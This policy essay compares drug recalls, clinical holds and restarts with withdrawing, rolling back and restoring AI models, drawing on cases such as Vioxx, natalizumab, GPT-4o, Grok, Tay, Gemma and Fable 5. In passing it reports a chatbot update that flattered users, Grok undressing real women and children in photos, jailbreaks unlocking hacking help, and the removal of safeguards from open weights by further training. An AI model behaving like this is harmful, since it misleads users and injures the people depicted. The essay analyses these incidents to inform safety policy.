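About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that trials missed, according to Moslemzadeh and colleagues. The fullest survey, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), covers withdrawals by companies and regulators from 1953 to 2013, but leaves out herbal and over-the-counter products.

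Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, in 18% of cases, followed by immune reactions, damage to the nervous system and heart problems. Deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals. Most obesity treatments have left the market because of side effects, according to an earlier review cited in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*.

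In 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, doctors' descriptions of individual patients. Only 7% rested on randomized trials or systematic reviews. Case reports work fairly well for liver failure, which is rare enough to make a doctor suspect the drug. A heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis is unlikely to raise that suspicion, which helps explain why rofecoxib stayed on sale until a placebo-controlled trial showed its heart risk.

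For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the side effect that led to withdrawal was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was three. First reports have been appearing sooner, but regulators and companies have not consistently acted on them faster. Rofecoxib's delay was fairly typical, with almost four years between the VIGOR trial and the drug's withdrawal.

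Countries often disagree about whether to withdraw a drug. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The diabetes drug Rezulin, which could destroy the liver, left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. Graham said the delay had probably killed or severely injured thousands of people, although safer diabetes drugs were available.

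African countries withdrew 63 of the products and European countries 309. Onakpoya and colleagues concluded that harmful drugs probably stay on sale longer in Africa, where many regulators lack staff and monitoring systems. They assumed that a drug withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across the continent, which may exaggerate the gap if some of the drugs were never sold in many African countries. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines another problem, that medicines can remain in official use after other countries have withdrawn them.

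### How a recall reaches patients

A drug recall passes through several businesses before it reaches a patient. Under the FDA's recall rules, the company first decides how far down the supply chain the recall should go, since a minor fault may require recalling the product only from wholesalers. It then writes to its direct customers to tell them to stop selling the product and explain how to return it. Wholesalers should pass the notice on to the pharmacies they supplied. The company then contacts some or all of these businesses to check that they received the notice and acted on it.

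The pharmacy is usually the first link in the supply chain that has patients' names, so when a drug is dangerous, the company and the regulator also rely on the news to reach patients. On the day Merck announced the withdrawal of Vioxx, the FDA and Health Canada (2004) told people taking it to ask their doctors about other treatments. Merck could stop new sales quickly, but a patient who missed the news could go on taking the tablets at home until they ran out.

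### How a hosted model disappears

A hosted model also reaches people through other businesses, but they all depend on a running copy of it. Once nobody runs the model, users have no leftover supply. The exception is a model whose weights people have already copied.

The provider has most control over its own apps, where it can switch every user to another model at once. Software companies usually connect to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it requests. They can pin a program to a dated version so that updates don't change how the program behaves. OpenAI still offers versions of GPT-4o from August and November 2024, and a customer pinned to either one would not have received the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. But pinning can also leave customers using a faulty version after the provider has corrected the fault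 in its own app, so a safety withdrawal has to cover pinned versions too.

Other customers get the model from a cloud company. When the US government lifted its order on Fable 5, Anthropic restored the model to its own services first and promised to return it to the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. Planned retirement dates can also differ, and Anthropic warns cloud customers to check which ones apply to them. Microsoft lists one date after which new customers can't start using a model on its cloud and another on which the model retires. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, may change its notice periods to fit the model developer's schedule.

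Withdrawing a model can also break products built on it. Make, a service that lets people automate office tasks, warned that customers' automations using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after June 15, 2026, unless the customers chose a new model themselves (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). Someone who relies on such an automation may never have heard of the model it uses.

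Providers give notice of planned retirements so that these businesses can adapt:

| Provider | Models | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialized versions and image generators | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released models | 60 days |

OpenAI does not always seem to meet its own standard. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API, although both appear to be generally available models. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data, shut down on the same day as the model they are based on. Some developers, however, may be able to keep using a model after its official shutdown by arranging dedicated computing capacity. To withdraw a model because it was dangerous, OpenAI would have to end those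 arrangements too.

The notice periods don't protect customers in an emergency. OpenAI reserves the right to shut a model down sooner for safety or legal reasons, and Fable 5 went offline within hours of the government's letter. Cutting off a hosted model is more complete than recalling a drug, but also more abrupt. Every program that depends on the model stops working at about the same time, unless its developer has prepared a replacement.

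### What people use instead

The benefit of a withdrawal depends partly on what replaces the product. For rofecoxib, the most common alternative was celecoxib (Celebrex), which works in a similar way. In the California records, the risk of serious heart disease was 1.47 times as high for people taking standard doses of rofecoxib as for people taking celecoxib, though the estimate was imprecise. If that ratio also applied in the placebo trial, switching everyone to celecoxib would have prevented about two-thirds of the extra heart attacks and strokes.

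Another trial then found that celecoxib could also be dangerous. NEJM Clinician reported that serious heart problems, strokes or cardiovascular death occurred in 2.3% of people taking 200 mg twice a day and 1% of those on placebo. If celecoxib was that risky for ordinary patients, switching to it from rofecoxib would have prevented little or none of the harm. These two groups had only 23 such events, too few to show which estimate was closer to the truth. Patients who went back to older painkillers faced a higher risk of ulcers, which rofecoxib was meant to reduce.

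Some patients have no good alternative, which is one reason the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab returned to the market after its makers withdrew it.

Replacing an AI model can be much quicker. OpenAI's schedule lists a substitute for each retiring model, and a developer may need to change only one line of code. But the new model may answer differently, cost more or take longer, so OpenAI advises developers to send typical requests to both models and compare the results before switching. Researchers who want to repeat an old experiment need the original model. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says it hopes to make past models available again someday. A substitute is also little comfort to people attached to one model's personality, as the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT showed.

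### Whether withdrawal matters when rivals remain

Anthropic argued against the order on Fable 5 on the grounds that other models offered the same hacking help. If so, removing Fable 5 would inconvenience its honest users and barely slow an attacker. Anthropic has since built this idea into a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the four criteria is "capability gain," or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find.

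The argument is strongest when people seek out the dangerous ability, because a criminal who loses one model will try another. It is much weaker for harms that users don't choose. Most people who received the flattering GPT-4o had simply opened ChatGPT, and few would have looked for an equally flattering rival after the rollback. Withdrawing that version could therefore protect them even if other companies' chatbots had the same fault.

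A bigger weakness is that every company can make the same argument. If three models can all help with an attack, each maker can say that withdrawing its own would achieve nothing, so all three stay available. The baseline also rises with each release. A jailbreak that scores high for capability gain in June may score low in December because weaker models have caught up, even though attackers can do more damage by then.

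Drug regulators avoid this problem by judging each product on its own risks. The maker of an unsafe drug can't keep it on sale by showing that a competitor's drug is just as bad, though that would be a reason to examine the competitor's drug too. After rofecoxib was withdrawn, regulators reviewed the related painkillers. Valdecoxib left the US market in 2005, while celecoxib stayed on sale with a prominent warning about heart risk.

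Regulators consider whether alternatives exist, as the FDA did when it let some gene therapy trials resume in 2003. A serious risk is much harder to justify in one of many painkillers. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label but withdrew it partly because of "the availability of alternative therapies" (KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*). Anthropic, by contrast, cited substitutes as a reason not to withdraw. Both arguments can be sound, because a withdrawal is more useful when the substitutes are safer than when they are equally dangerous.

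The value of withdrawing Fable 5 depends on which abilities the jailbreak could unlock. If it unlocked only abilities that older models also had, the withdrawal did little to stop attackers. If it could have unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, as the government feared, withdrawing the model for 18 days denied attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere.

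## What remains after the stop

Attackers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter, though they may have had substitutes. Few drugs leave a patient's body that quickly, and some never leave it. But ending exposure to a drug or a model does not necessarily undo its effects. After a drug is stopped, part of the last dose may still be active, and an injury can remain long after the drug has gone.

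### How fast a drug leaves the body

The body usually removes a constant fraction of a drug each hour. A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it, and doctors call its clearance after the last dose washout. The fraction left after time *t* is:

fraction left = (1/2)^(*t* / half-life)

After five half-lives, about 3% of a drug remains, and doctors often treat it as gone. Rofecoxib has a half-life of about 17 hours, so a patient who took a last tablet on the day Merck withdrew the drug reached that level about three and a half days later.

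The formula doesn't work if a high dose overwhelms the enzymes that break the drug down, because the body then removes a smaller fraction of the drug each hour. This may have happened in Rennes.

The formula also covers only the drug in the blood, and the drug may do its damage elsewhere. In the final fialuridine trial, the first patient to be hospitalized had taken the last dose 17 days earlier. The drug's half-life is 28 to 30 hours, so less than 0.01% of it should have been left in the blood. But fialuridine had already entered the DNA of the patient's mitochondria, and the liver continued to fail.

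Doctors can sometimes clear a stopped drug from the body faster. The arthritis drug leflunomide can stay in the body for up to two years because the gut keeps reabsorbing its active form. A powder called cholestyramine binds the drug in the gut and removes most of it in about 11 days.

Long-acting injections are much harder to reverse than tablets. Cabotegravir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, has a half-life of about 41 hours as a tablet, so it is nearly gone after nine days. Injected into muscle, it has a half-life of roughly 6 to 12 weeks because it enters the blood slowly, and it takes between seven months and more than a year to fall as far. A patient who reacts badly can refuse the next injection, but doctors cannot remove the drug already injected. They can therefore prescribe the tablets for a month first to see whether the patient tolerates the drug. The slow decline is also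 dangerous because a low level of cabotegravir may fail to prevent an infection and then help drug-resistant virus spread through the body.

### Implants and gene therapy

Removing an implant may be riskier than leaving it in. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal hip joint that about 93,000 people had received. Hospitals could return unopened boxes, but patients whose joints were failing needed a second hip operation, and many others kept the joint and had regular checks. In 2019 the FDA asked Allergan to recall its textured breast implants, which had caused a rare cancer of the immune system. The agency did not recommend removal for women without symptoms, because their cancer risk was low. Both recalls ended new use of the device but left most existing ones in patients.

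Doctors cannot remove a gene therapy from the billions of cells that have taken it up. In the Paris trial, the retrovirus became part of the DNA of the boys' stem cells, which can go on producing blood for life. The vector in Elevidys mostly stays outside the chromosomes, so cell division would gradually dilute it, but muscle cells seldom divide. This is one reason a single infusion can work for years. A clinical hold can therefore protect only patients who have not yet been treated. The FDA recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for vectors that insert themselves into DNA, and up to five years for the type used in Elevidys, so that doctors can treat delayed harm early.

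To make a cell therapy reversible, some researchers add a gene that kills the modified cells when the patient takes a particular drug. In a small trial reported in 2011, one dose of such a drug destroyed more than 90% of the modified immune cells within 30 minutes. The researchers had to add the gene before treatment, and killing the cells could not repair damage they had already done.

Some injuries heal after a drug is stopped, while others last or appear later. The London volunteers' T-cell counts recovered within a month, but one of the Rennes volunteers was left with lasting memory problems and another with poor coordination. Heart muscle that dies in a heart attack does not grow back. Some daughters of women who took DES developed cancer years after the drug had left the body.

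### The service and the copies

People can be exposed to an AI model through the hosted service, copies of the weights, and effects already in the world, such as images, code and beliefs.

A hosted service has almost no washout. Once OpenAI had moved a user back to the older GPT-4o, that user's next message went to the older version. The withdrawn version may still have a small effect in old conversations continued after the rollback, because the restored model receives the earlier flattering replies as input. Starting a new conversation would remove most of this effect.

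A developer cannot recall model weights that others have already downloaded. Meta had published Galactica's weights in five sizes and left them available when it closed the demo, so people with suitable hardware could still run the model. Deleting the files would have stopped new downloads from Meta, but not the use or sharing of existing copies.

Google made a similar partial stop in 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that its open-weight model Gemma had generated false criminal allegations against her. On October 31 Google said it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for building AI apps, "to prevent confusion," according to VentureBeat. TechCrunch (2025) reported that developers could still send the model requests through Google's API, and *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* reported that they could still download it. Google's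 stated concern was about people who were not developers, and removing Gemma from the website was a reasonable remedy for them. But the removal did not correct the model, and any product built on a downloaded copy kept the fault.

OpenAI considered this problem before releasing its first open-weight model since GPT-2. On July 11, 2025, about a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed it for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo). His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025).

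The roughly three-week delay resembled a clinical hold before the first dose, except that OpenAI imposed it on itself. The company also trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach its "high" risk level. That is a sensible test for open weights, because users can remove a model's safeguards with further training and the company can't restore them.

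### The Grok images

In late December 2025, xAI let users of its social network, X, edit any posted picture with Grok in one click. Many used it to undress women and children in photographs. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted from December 31 to January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

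The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher estimate, which covers 11 days and includes sexualized images of men and children. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images and classed 65% as sexualized, which implies a total of about 3 million. In the sample, 101 images appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 overall. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The researchers counted pictures of people in swimwear and did not see users' requests, so the 3 million includes some images that people had agreed to and some that did not start from a real photograph.

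xAI restricted the feature in steps. It limited image creation on X to paying users on January 8 or 9, depending on the account, and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14. As Conger and colleagues found, these limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Some countries blocked Grok entirely, but a block does not remove an image that is already on X.

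Takedowns removed only some of the images. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If the sample was representative, nearly 7,000 of these images were still accessible a week after the 11 days had ended. Even when X removed a post, the picture could remain available at its own web address. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualized images of famous women were still on Grok's platform.

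Nobody has counted the copies that people saved or sent to others. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over Grok, alleging that abusers turned one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs into illegal images that then spread online (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Investigators might trace some copies through the reports that xAI sends to a US center for missing and exploited children, but the center has said that more than 90% of those reports lack the information needed to be useful. X says it acted promptly to tighten its protections.

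Platforms can also compute a digital fingerprint of a known image and block new uploads of it. This can slow its spread on sites that take part, but it does little about altered copies or private messages. In September 2026 the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

### Code, beliefs and later models

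Code written by a model keeps running after the model is withdrawn. If the model tended to make a particular security mistake, a rollback prevents new instances, but programmers have to find and repair the old ones. They have an advantage over Merck, which had no list of patients, because software teams usually keep a dated record of every change, and it may show which changes an AI made. Correcting the code also removes the fault completely, which seldom happens with an injured organ.

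A rollback does not correct what users already believe. When OpenAI restored the older version of GPT-4o, a user whom the flattering version had called a prophet would not have received a retraction. Habits may be easier to reverse. The ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues paid to give up AI assistants were still slightly less lonely two weeks after the break ended.

Text written by a model can also reach its successors and competitors, because developers train new models on text from the web. In December 2023 Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's rules. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had accidentally included some in Grok's training data. Retiring the version of ChatGPT that wrote those answers would not have changed Grok. To remove their influence, xAI would have had to train Grok further or rebuild it from cleaner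 data.

| Exposure | Time to stop | What the stop undoes | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-acting tablet, such as rofecoxib | Days after the last dose | Nearly all the drug in the blood | Damaged organs |
| Long-acting injection, such as cabotegravir | Seven months to over a year after the last dose | Future doses | The last dose, until it fades |
| Hip or breast implant | At once for new patients; an operation for others | The device itself, if a surgeon removes it | Damaged tissue, and devices left in place |
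| Gene therapy | At once for new patients; usually never for treated ones | Treatment of people still waiting | The new gene, and any harm from the vector |
| Hosted model | Hours to about a day | All new answers | Old answers and their effects |
| Open weights | Minutes for the maker's own downloads; never for copies | New downloads from the maker | Copies, and models built from them |
| Images and text online | Days to months, one site at a time | Copies that platforms find | Saved copies, reposts and training data |
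| Code | As long as repairs take | Faults that programmers find | Faults that they miss |
| Beliefs and habits | Unknown; perhaps weeks for some habits | New encouragement from the model | Decisions that people have already made |

### The case for releasing early

There is a serious argument for releasing models early because they can be rolled back quickly. In a 2025 interview, Altman said that the only proper way to address AI's risks was "to ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If he was thinking of hosted models, which OpenAI can withdraw, the remark is consistent with the caution he showed over open weights a few months later, though the two positions sound opposed.

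Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out the argument in a two-period model. Let *b* be the benefit of full use in one period, *d* the damage per period if the AI turns out to be harmful, μ the chance that it is harmful, and δ, between 0 and 1, the weight given to the second period. The damage exceeds the benefit, so nobody would keep using an AI they knew to be harmful. The central assumption is that people can discover the harm only by using the AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely, up to certainty when everyone uses it.

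Suppose that society can reverse a release. Full release yields *b* in the first period, with expected damage of μ*d*. If the AI is safe, society gets *b* again in the second period. If it is harmful, society withdraws it and gets nothing more. The total is *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*, so full release is worthwhile when:

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the model give a plus.

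For example, if the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and δ is 0.9, release without learning from use is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning and rollback, the limit rises to 39%. Between those limits, society accepts an expected loss in the first period because it may discover a safe and useful technology.

In Gans's model, the best release strategy is much more cautious if society can't reverse the release. With the same numbers, full release at the start is best only when the chance of harm is below 15%. At 25%, the best choice is to start with half the possible use and expand only if no harm appears.

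The argument for early release is good for faults that people notice quickly and that leave little behind, such as most of Galactica's false references. It is weak for Grok's images, even though xAI hosted the model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced an average of 190 sexualized images a minute. At that rate, about 180,000 such images would still have been on X if xAI had shut down the feature after 16 hours, the time Microsoft took to withdraw Tay.

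Lasting damage lowers the calculated limit for full release. If half of the first period's damage continued into the second despite the rollback, the limit would fall from 39% to 28%. If all of it continued, the limit would be 22%, lower than when nobody could learn anything from use. A company that calls its release reversible because it can switch off the servers is leaving this damage out.

The argument is also based on more exposure than a company usually needs to learn about a risk. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues includes a minimum number of users needed to reveal the risk with certainty. If that number is much smaller than the population, a company can learn what it needs from a limited test. By the rule of three, watching 3 million users would give a company a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in a million. That is 0.6% of the 500 million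 people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. A larger release would help only if the harm were rarer, took many people to produce, or were too hard to recognize from one case.

Users may also find it hard to go back to working without AI. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who do a task either by themselves or with AI, copy more successful colleagues, and lose skill when they rely on AI. A temporary improvement in what AI offers, such as a period of low prices, can leave the whole group relying on it after the improvement has ended. This theoretical result doesn't show how fast real programmers or doctors lose their skills. But if it is broadly right, a rollback after five years could be much more disruptive than one after five days, even though the provider takes the same steps.

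The people who decide on a rollback may not be the people harmed by a delay. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that developers don't fully count harm to others and may be too optimistic about it. They therefore want a regulator to decide whether a model needs a limited test first, and then whether to allow its general release or withdraw it. This is fairly close to how the FDA handles a new drug.

### The case for holding back

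If nobody can reverse a release, waiting is valuable because new information may arrive while stopping is still possible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth.

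In that model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both use and waiting. They assume that the scale of a technology can never fall, and recommend a limit on how much a company can expand it in each period. The regulator raises the limit or keeps it in place as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result when the regulator knows neither what the company knows nor how much it cares about harm to others.

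Drug trials limit how quickly exposure grows by moving from 80 people to several hundred and then to thousands. A developer can expand access to a hosted model in the same way, but not to open weights, because it can't cap the number of users at, say, 1,000 after publication. A regulator could limit how quickly use of open weights grows only by acting before publication, which in practice means a hold.

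A hold is useful only if somebody investigates the right risk in the meantime. OpenAI had named tests to run during its delay in July 2025. EU law required X to assess serious risks from its services, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. More time before the launch would have changed little if X had spent it on the same kind of assessment. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December 2026, and it removes the need to predict how many people would misuse them. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

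Permanence alone is also a poor reason to withhold a model. Galactica's weights have been available since 2022, and no serious harm from them is publicly known. Caution is warranted when a model could cause severe harm that nobody could then stop, but the chance of that may be very small for a weak model. Withholding such a model for long would keep researchers from studying and adapting it, and would protect hardly anyone.

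If a company hosts a model for several months before publishing the weights, it can correct faults that users find while it still controls every copy and can withdraw the model. But users of a hosted model can't retrain it to remove its safeguards, so even a long period without trouble would reveal little about what criminals could do with the weights. The company would have to test that itself before publication, by attacking its own copy as OpenAI did.

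## What must be shown before a restart

A company that stops a trial or pulls a model usually hopes to bring it back. When a drug trial is on clinical hold, the FDA follows a written procedure to decide when the evidence is good enough to resume. An AI company usually makes that decision itself, although governments set the terms for the return of ChatGPT in Italy and of Fable 5.

Four questions help in judging a restart. Did anyone find the cause of the problem? Did outsiders test the fix? Were the conditions for restarting public? Did anyone watch for trouble afterward?

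### The complete response

The FDA's hold letter lists the steps a sponsor must take, and a complete response can cover them all without solving every problem. For example, a sponsor might send the animal study the agency asked for, but the hold would continue if the results failed to reassure the reviewers.

The 30-day period for the FDA's reply starts only when the sponsor's response to the hold is complete. Staff at the FDA's drug center have 14 days to tell a sponsor that something is missing, according to the center's manual. The biologics center has up to 30 days, so a sponsor that forgets one item could lose a month before the 30-day period starts. Under older FDA guidance, sponsors should leave out anything unrelated to the hold and type "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large, bold letters at the top of the cover letter. If the sponsor sends more data during the review, the agency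 may restart the 30-day period.

Congress set the 30-day limit on the FDA's reply in 1997, but a sponsor gains little if the agency misses it. Staff must telephone to explain the delay, and the trial stays on hold until the agency gives permission to restart, however long that takes. A new trial, by contrast, may begin if the FDA has not objected within 30 days.

The director of the reviewing division can lift the hold, continue it or replace it with a partial hold. The director can also continue it if reviewers find a new problem in the sponsor's response. A partial hold lets the trial go ahead with restrictions, and sponsors can often propose suitable ones. For example, the sponsor can lower the dose if the animal data don't support the planned one, or exclude a group of patients that faces a much higher risk. If the drug might harm the liver, investigators can test participants' blood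 more often and stop dosing when the results worsen.

### How much the sponsor must know about the cause

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a trial may resume when the sponsor corrects the problems or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that it can proceed. The sponsor doesn't always have to prove what caused an injury, because there may not have been one if the FDA stopped the trial over missing information or poor manufacturing.

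After an injury, the sponsor may be able to show that its product was not responsible. After authorities reached that conclusion about the boy in Brazil, Elevidys shipments resumed for patients who could walk. If the product was responsible, the sponsor can try to make the harm less likely or limit treatment to patients for whom the risk is worth taking. The FDA took the second approach with retroviral gene therapy in 2003, because nobody could yet prevent the leukemias.

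This flexibility is sensible because a rare injury gives researchers few cases to study, and requiring full proof could keep a useful drug from patients for years. However, a product can also return while its maker and the regulator still misunderstand the danger, as happened with natalizumab.

### Natalizumab, 2005–2006

Natalizumab (Tysabri) is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The drug keeps immune cells from entering the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004, based on one year of trial data. In *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (2014), Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, put the reduction in relapses at about 68% compared with placebo. That was a larger effect than existing drugs had.

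In February 2005 the FDA received reports that two trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables people. Both had taken natalizumab with interferon, one for 28 months and the other for 36. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, suspended sales and trials, and the FDA put the trials on hold. Investigators then found a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. Two of the three patients died, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*.

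Doctors already knew that PML comes from the JC virus, which most people carry without harm, but they did not know which natalizumab patients would develop it. All three patients who had developed it had also taken other drugs that affect the immune system, so natalizumab might have been dangerous only in combination with them.

Biogen re-examined its trial participants and found no more cases among 1,869 MS patients treated for an average of 120 weeks. With three cases among about 3,000 people, the risk was about 1 in 1,000. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of recommendations for doctors, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. In February 2006, a year after the hold, the FDA let a trial resume.

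The agency's outside advisers met the next month. Patients who knew the drug might kill them asked for it back, and the committee voted unanimously for its return but disagreed about who should get it. According to Psychiatric Times, five of the twelve members opposed offering it as a first treatment. The FDA mostly followed their advice, recommending it for people whom other MS drugs had failed.

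Natalizumab went back on sale in June 2006 with a prominent warning and a program called TOUCH. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* sets out the main rules:

- Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it.
- Patients had to discuss the risks with their doctor and have a brain scan before the first infusion, so that doctors could later tell PML from worsening MS.
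- Doctors had to check each patient after three months, after six months and every six months from then on, and report to Biogen.
- Patients were to take natalizumab without other drugs that alter the immune system.

Doctors also had to stop treatment at the first sign of PML. Biogen had to follow 5,000 patients for five years in a separate study.

### What happened after natalizumab returned

In 2008 the FDA announced the first two PML cases since natalizumab's return. Neither patient had recently taken another immune drug, so natalizumab could cause the infection by itself. The rule against combining it with other drugs may have lowered the risk but had not removed it. The agency had warned of this possibility in 2006.

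The number of cases then rose quickly. The figures for 2011 and 2012 come from the medical news site MDedge, and those for 2015 come from *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*.

| Date | PML cases | Cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before the 2006 return | 3 | 1.0 |
| April 2011 | 102 | 1.2 |
| May 2012 | 212 | 2.1 |
| May 2013 | 359 | 3.0 |
| Mid-2015 | 566 | 4.0 |

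By 2013 the rate was above the upper limit of the trials' confidence interval. That interval accounted for chance in a small sample, but not for longer treatment. Trial patients had received about 18 monthly doses on average, and the risk grows with time on treatment. Among patients who had antibodies to the JC virus but had never taken immunosuppressants, Temple put the risk at less than 1 per 1,000 in the first two years, 3 per 1,000 in the next two and 7 per 1,000 in the two after that.

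The FDA had named longer treatment as a major uncertainty before it let the drug return. A temporary two-year limit would have dealt with that uncertainty directly. But it would have taken the drug from people who were doing well on it, and their MS could have returned to its earlier level within four to seven months.

Doctors can now predict the risk much better. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, estimate it at 1 in 10,000 for patients with no detectable antibodies to the virus and 1 in 113 for those with high antibody levels who have taken the drug for two to four years. They recommend a blood test about every six months. Stopping the drug at the first symptom protects patients less, because it can keep suppressing the immune system for up to 12 weeks after the last dose.

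Temple thought the drug's return in 2006 was clearly needed because patients had few alternatives. The decision still looks reasonable, but hundreds of people developed PML before doctors understood who was most at risk.

### Tay and Gemini

Microsoft said in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent." The company admitted to a "critical oversight" but did not explain it. Five days later, on March 30, 2016, it accidentally put Tay back online during testing.

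Tay began posting messages to itself and several other accounts. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reported that it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft soon made the account private and never officially relaunched the bot.

An accidental restart would be much less likely in a drug trial, where a pharmacist has to supply the drug and a doctor has to give it. One wrong setting may be enough to restart a hosted model. A company that decides to withdraw a dangerous model therefore also needs a technical lock, perhaps one that can be removed only with two people's approval.

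Google took about six months to restore Gemini's ability to make pictures of people, announcing its return on August 28, 2024, with a new image model, Imagen 3. Everyone could use Imagen 3, but at first only paying, English-speaking users could make pictures of people, according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*. Google's *New in Gemini* mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Google also barred realistic pictures of identifiable people, all pictures of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes.

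The new bans dealt mostly with dangers other than the one that caused the pause. They would reduce fake photographs of real people, but they would not stop Gemini from drawing an anonymous medieval king inaccurately. Users had to rely on the improved model and Google's tests to prevent such errors, and the announcement gave no scores that an outsider could use to judge them. Google did warn that not every image would be perfect.

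### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published its conditions for ChatGPT's return in advance. It would lift its order only if OpenAI met them by April 30, 2023, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023).

OpenAI sent the authority a note describing its changes, as ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported, and restored the service on April 28. Anyone could visit the website to confirm that the new privacy notices and objection form existed. It would have been harder to find out whether the age check kept children out or whether OpenAI honored the objections it received.

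ChatGPT returned before the Garante had decided whether OpenAI had trained it legally. The Garante had said it would lift the order because the measures would remove the urgency. Its investigation continued, partly through a European task force, according to a statement quoted by The Decoder (2023). A regulator can sensibly lift a temporary ban before ruling on legality, since an investigation may take years and the ban needs a reason to continue in the meantime.

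### How Fable 5 came back

The US government published no comparable list for Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell what the company had to do to get its restrictions lifted. After the order of June 12, 2026, senior Anthropic executives, including the co-founder Tom Brown, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. The officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

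On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

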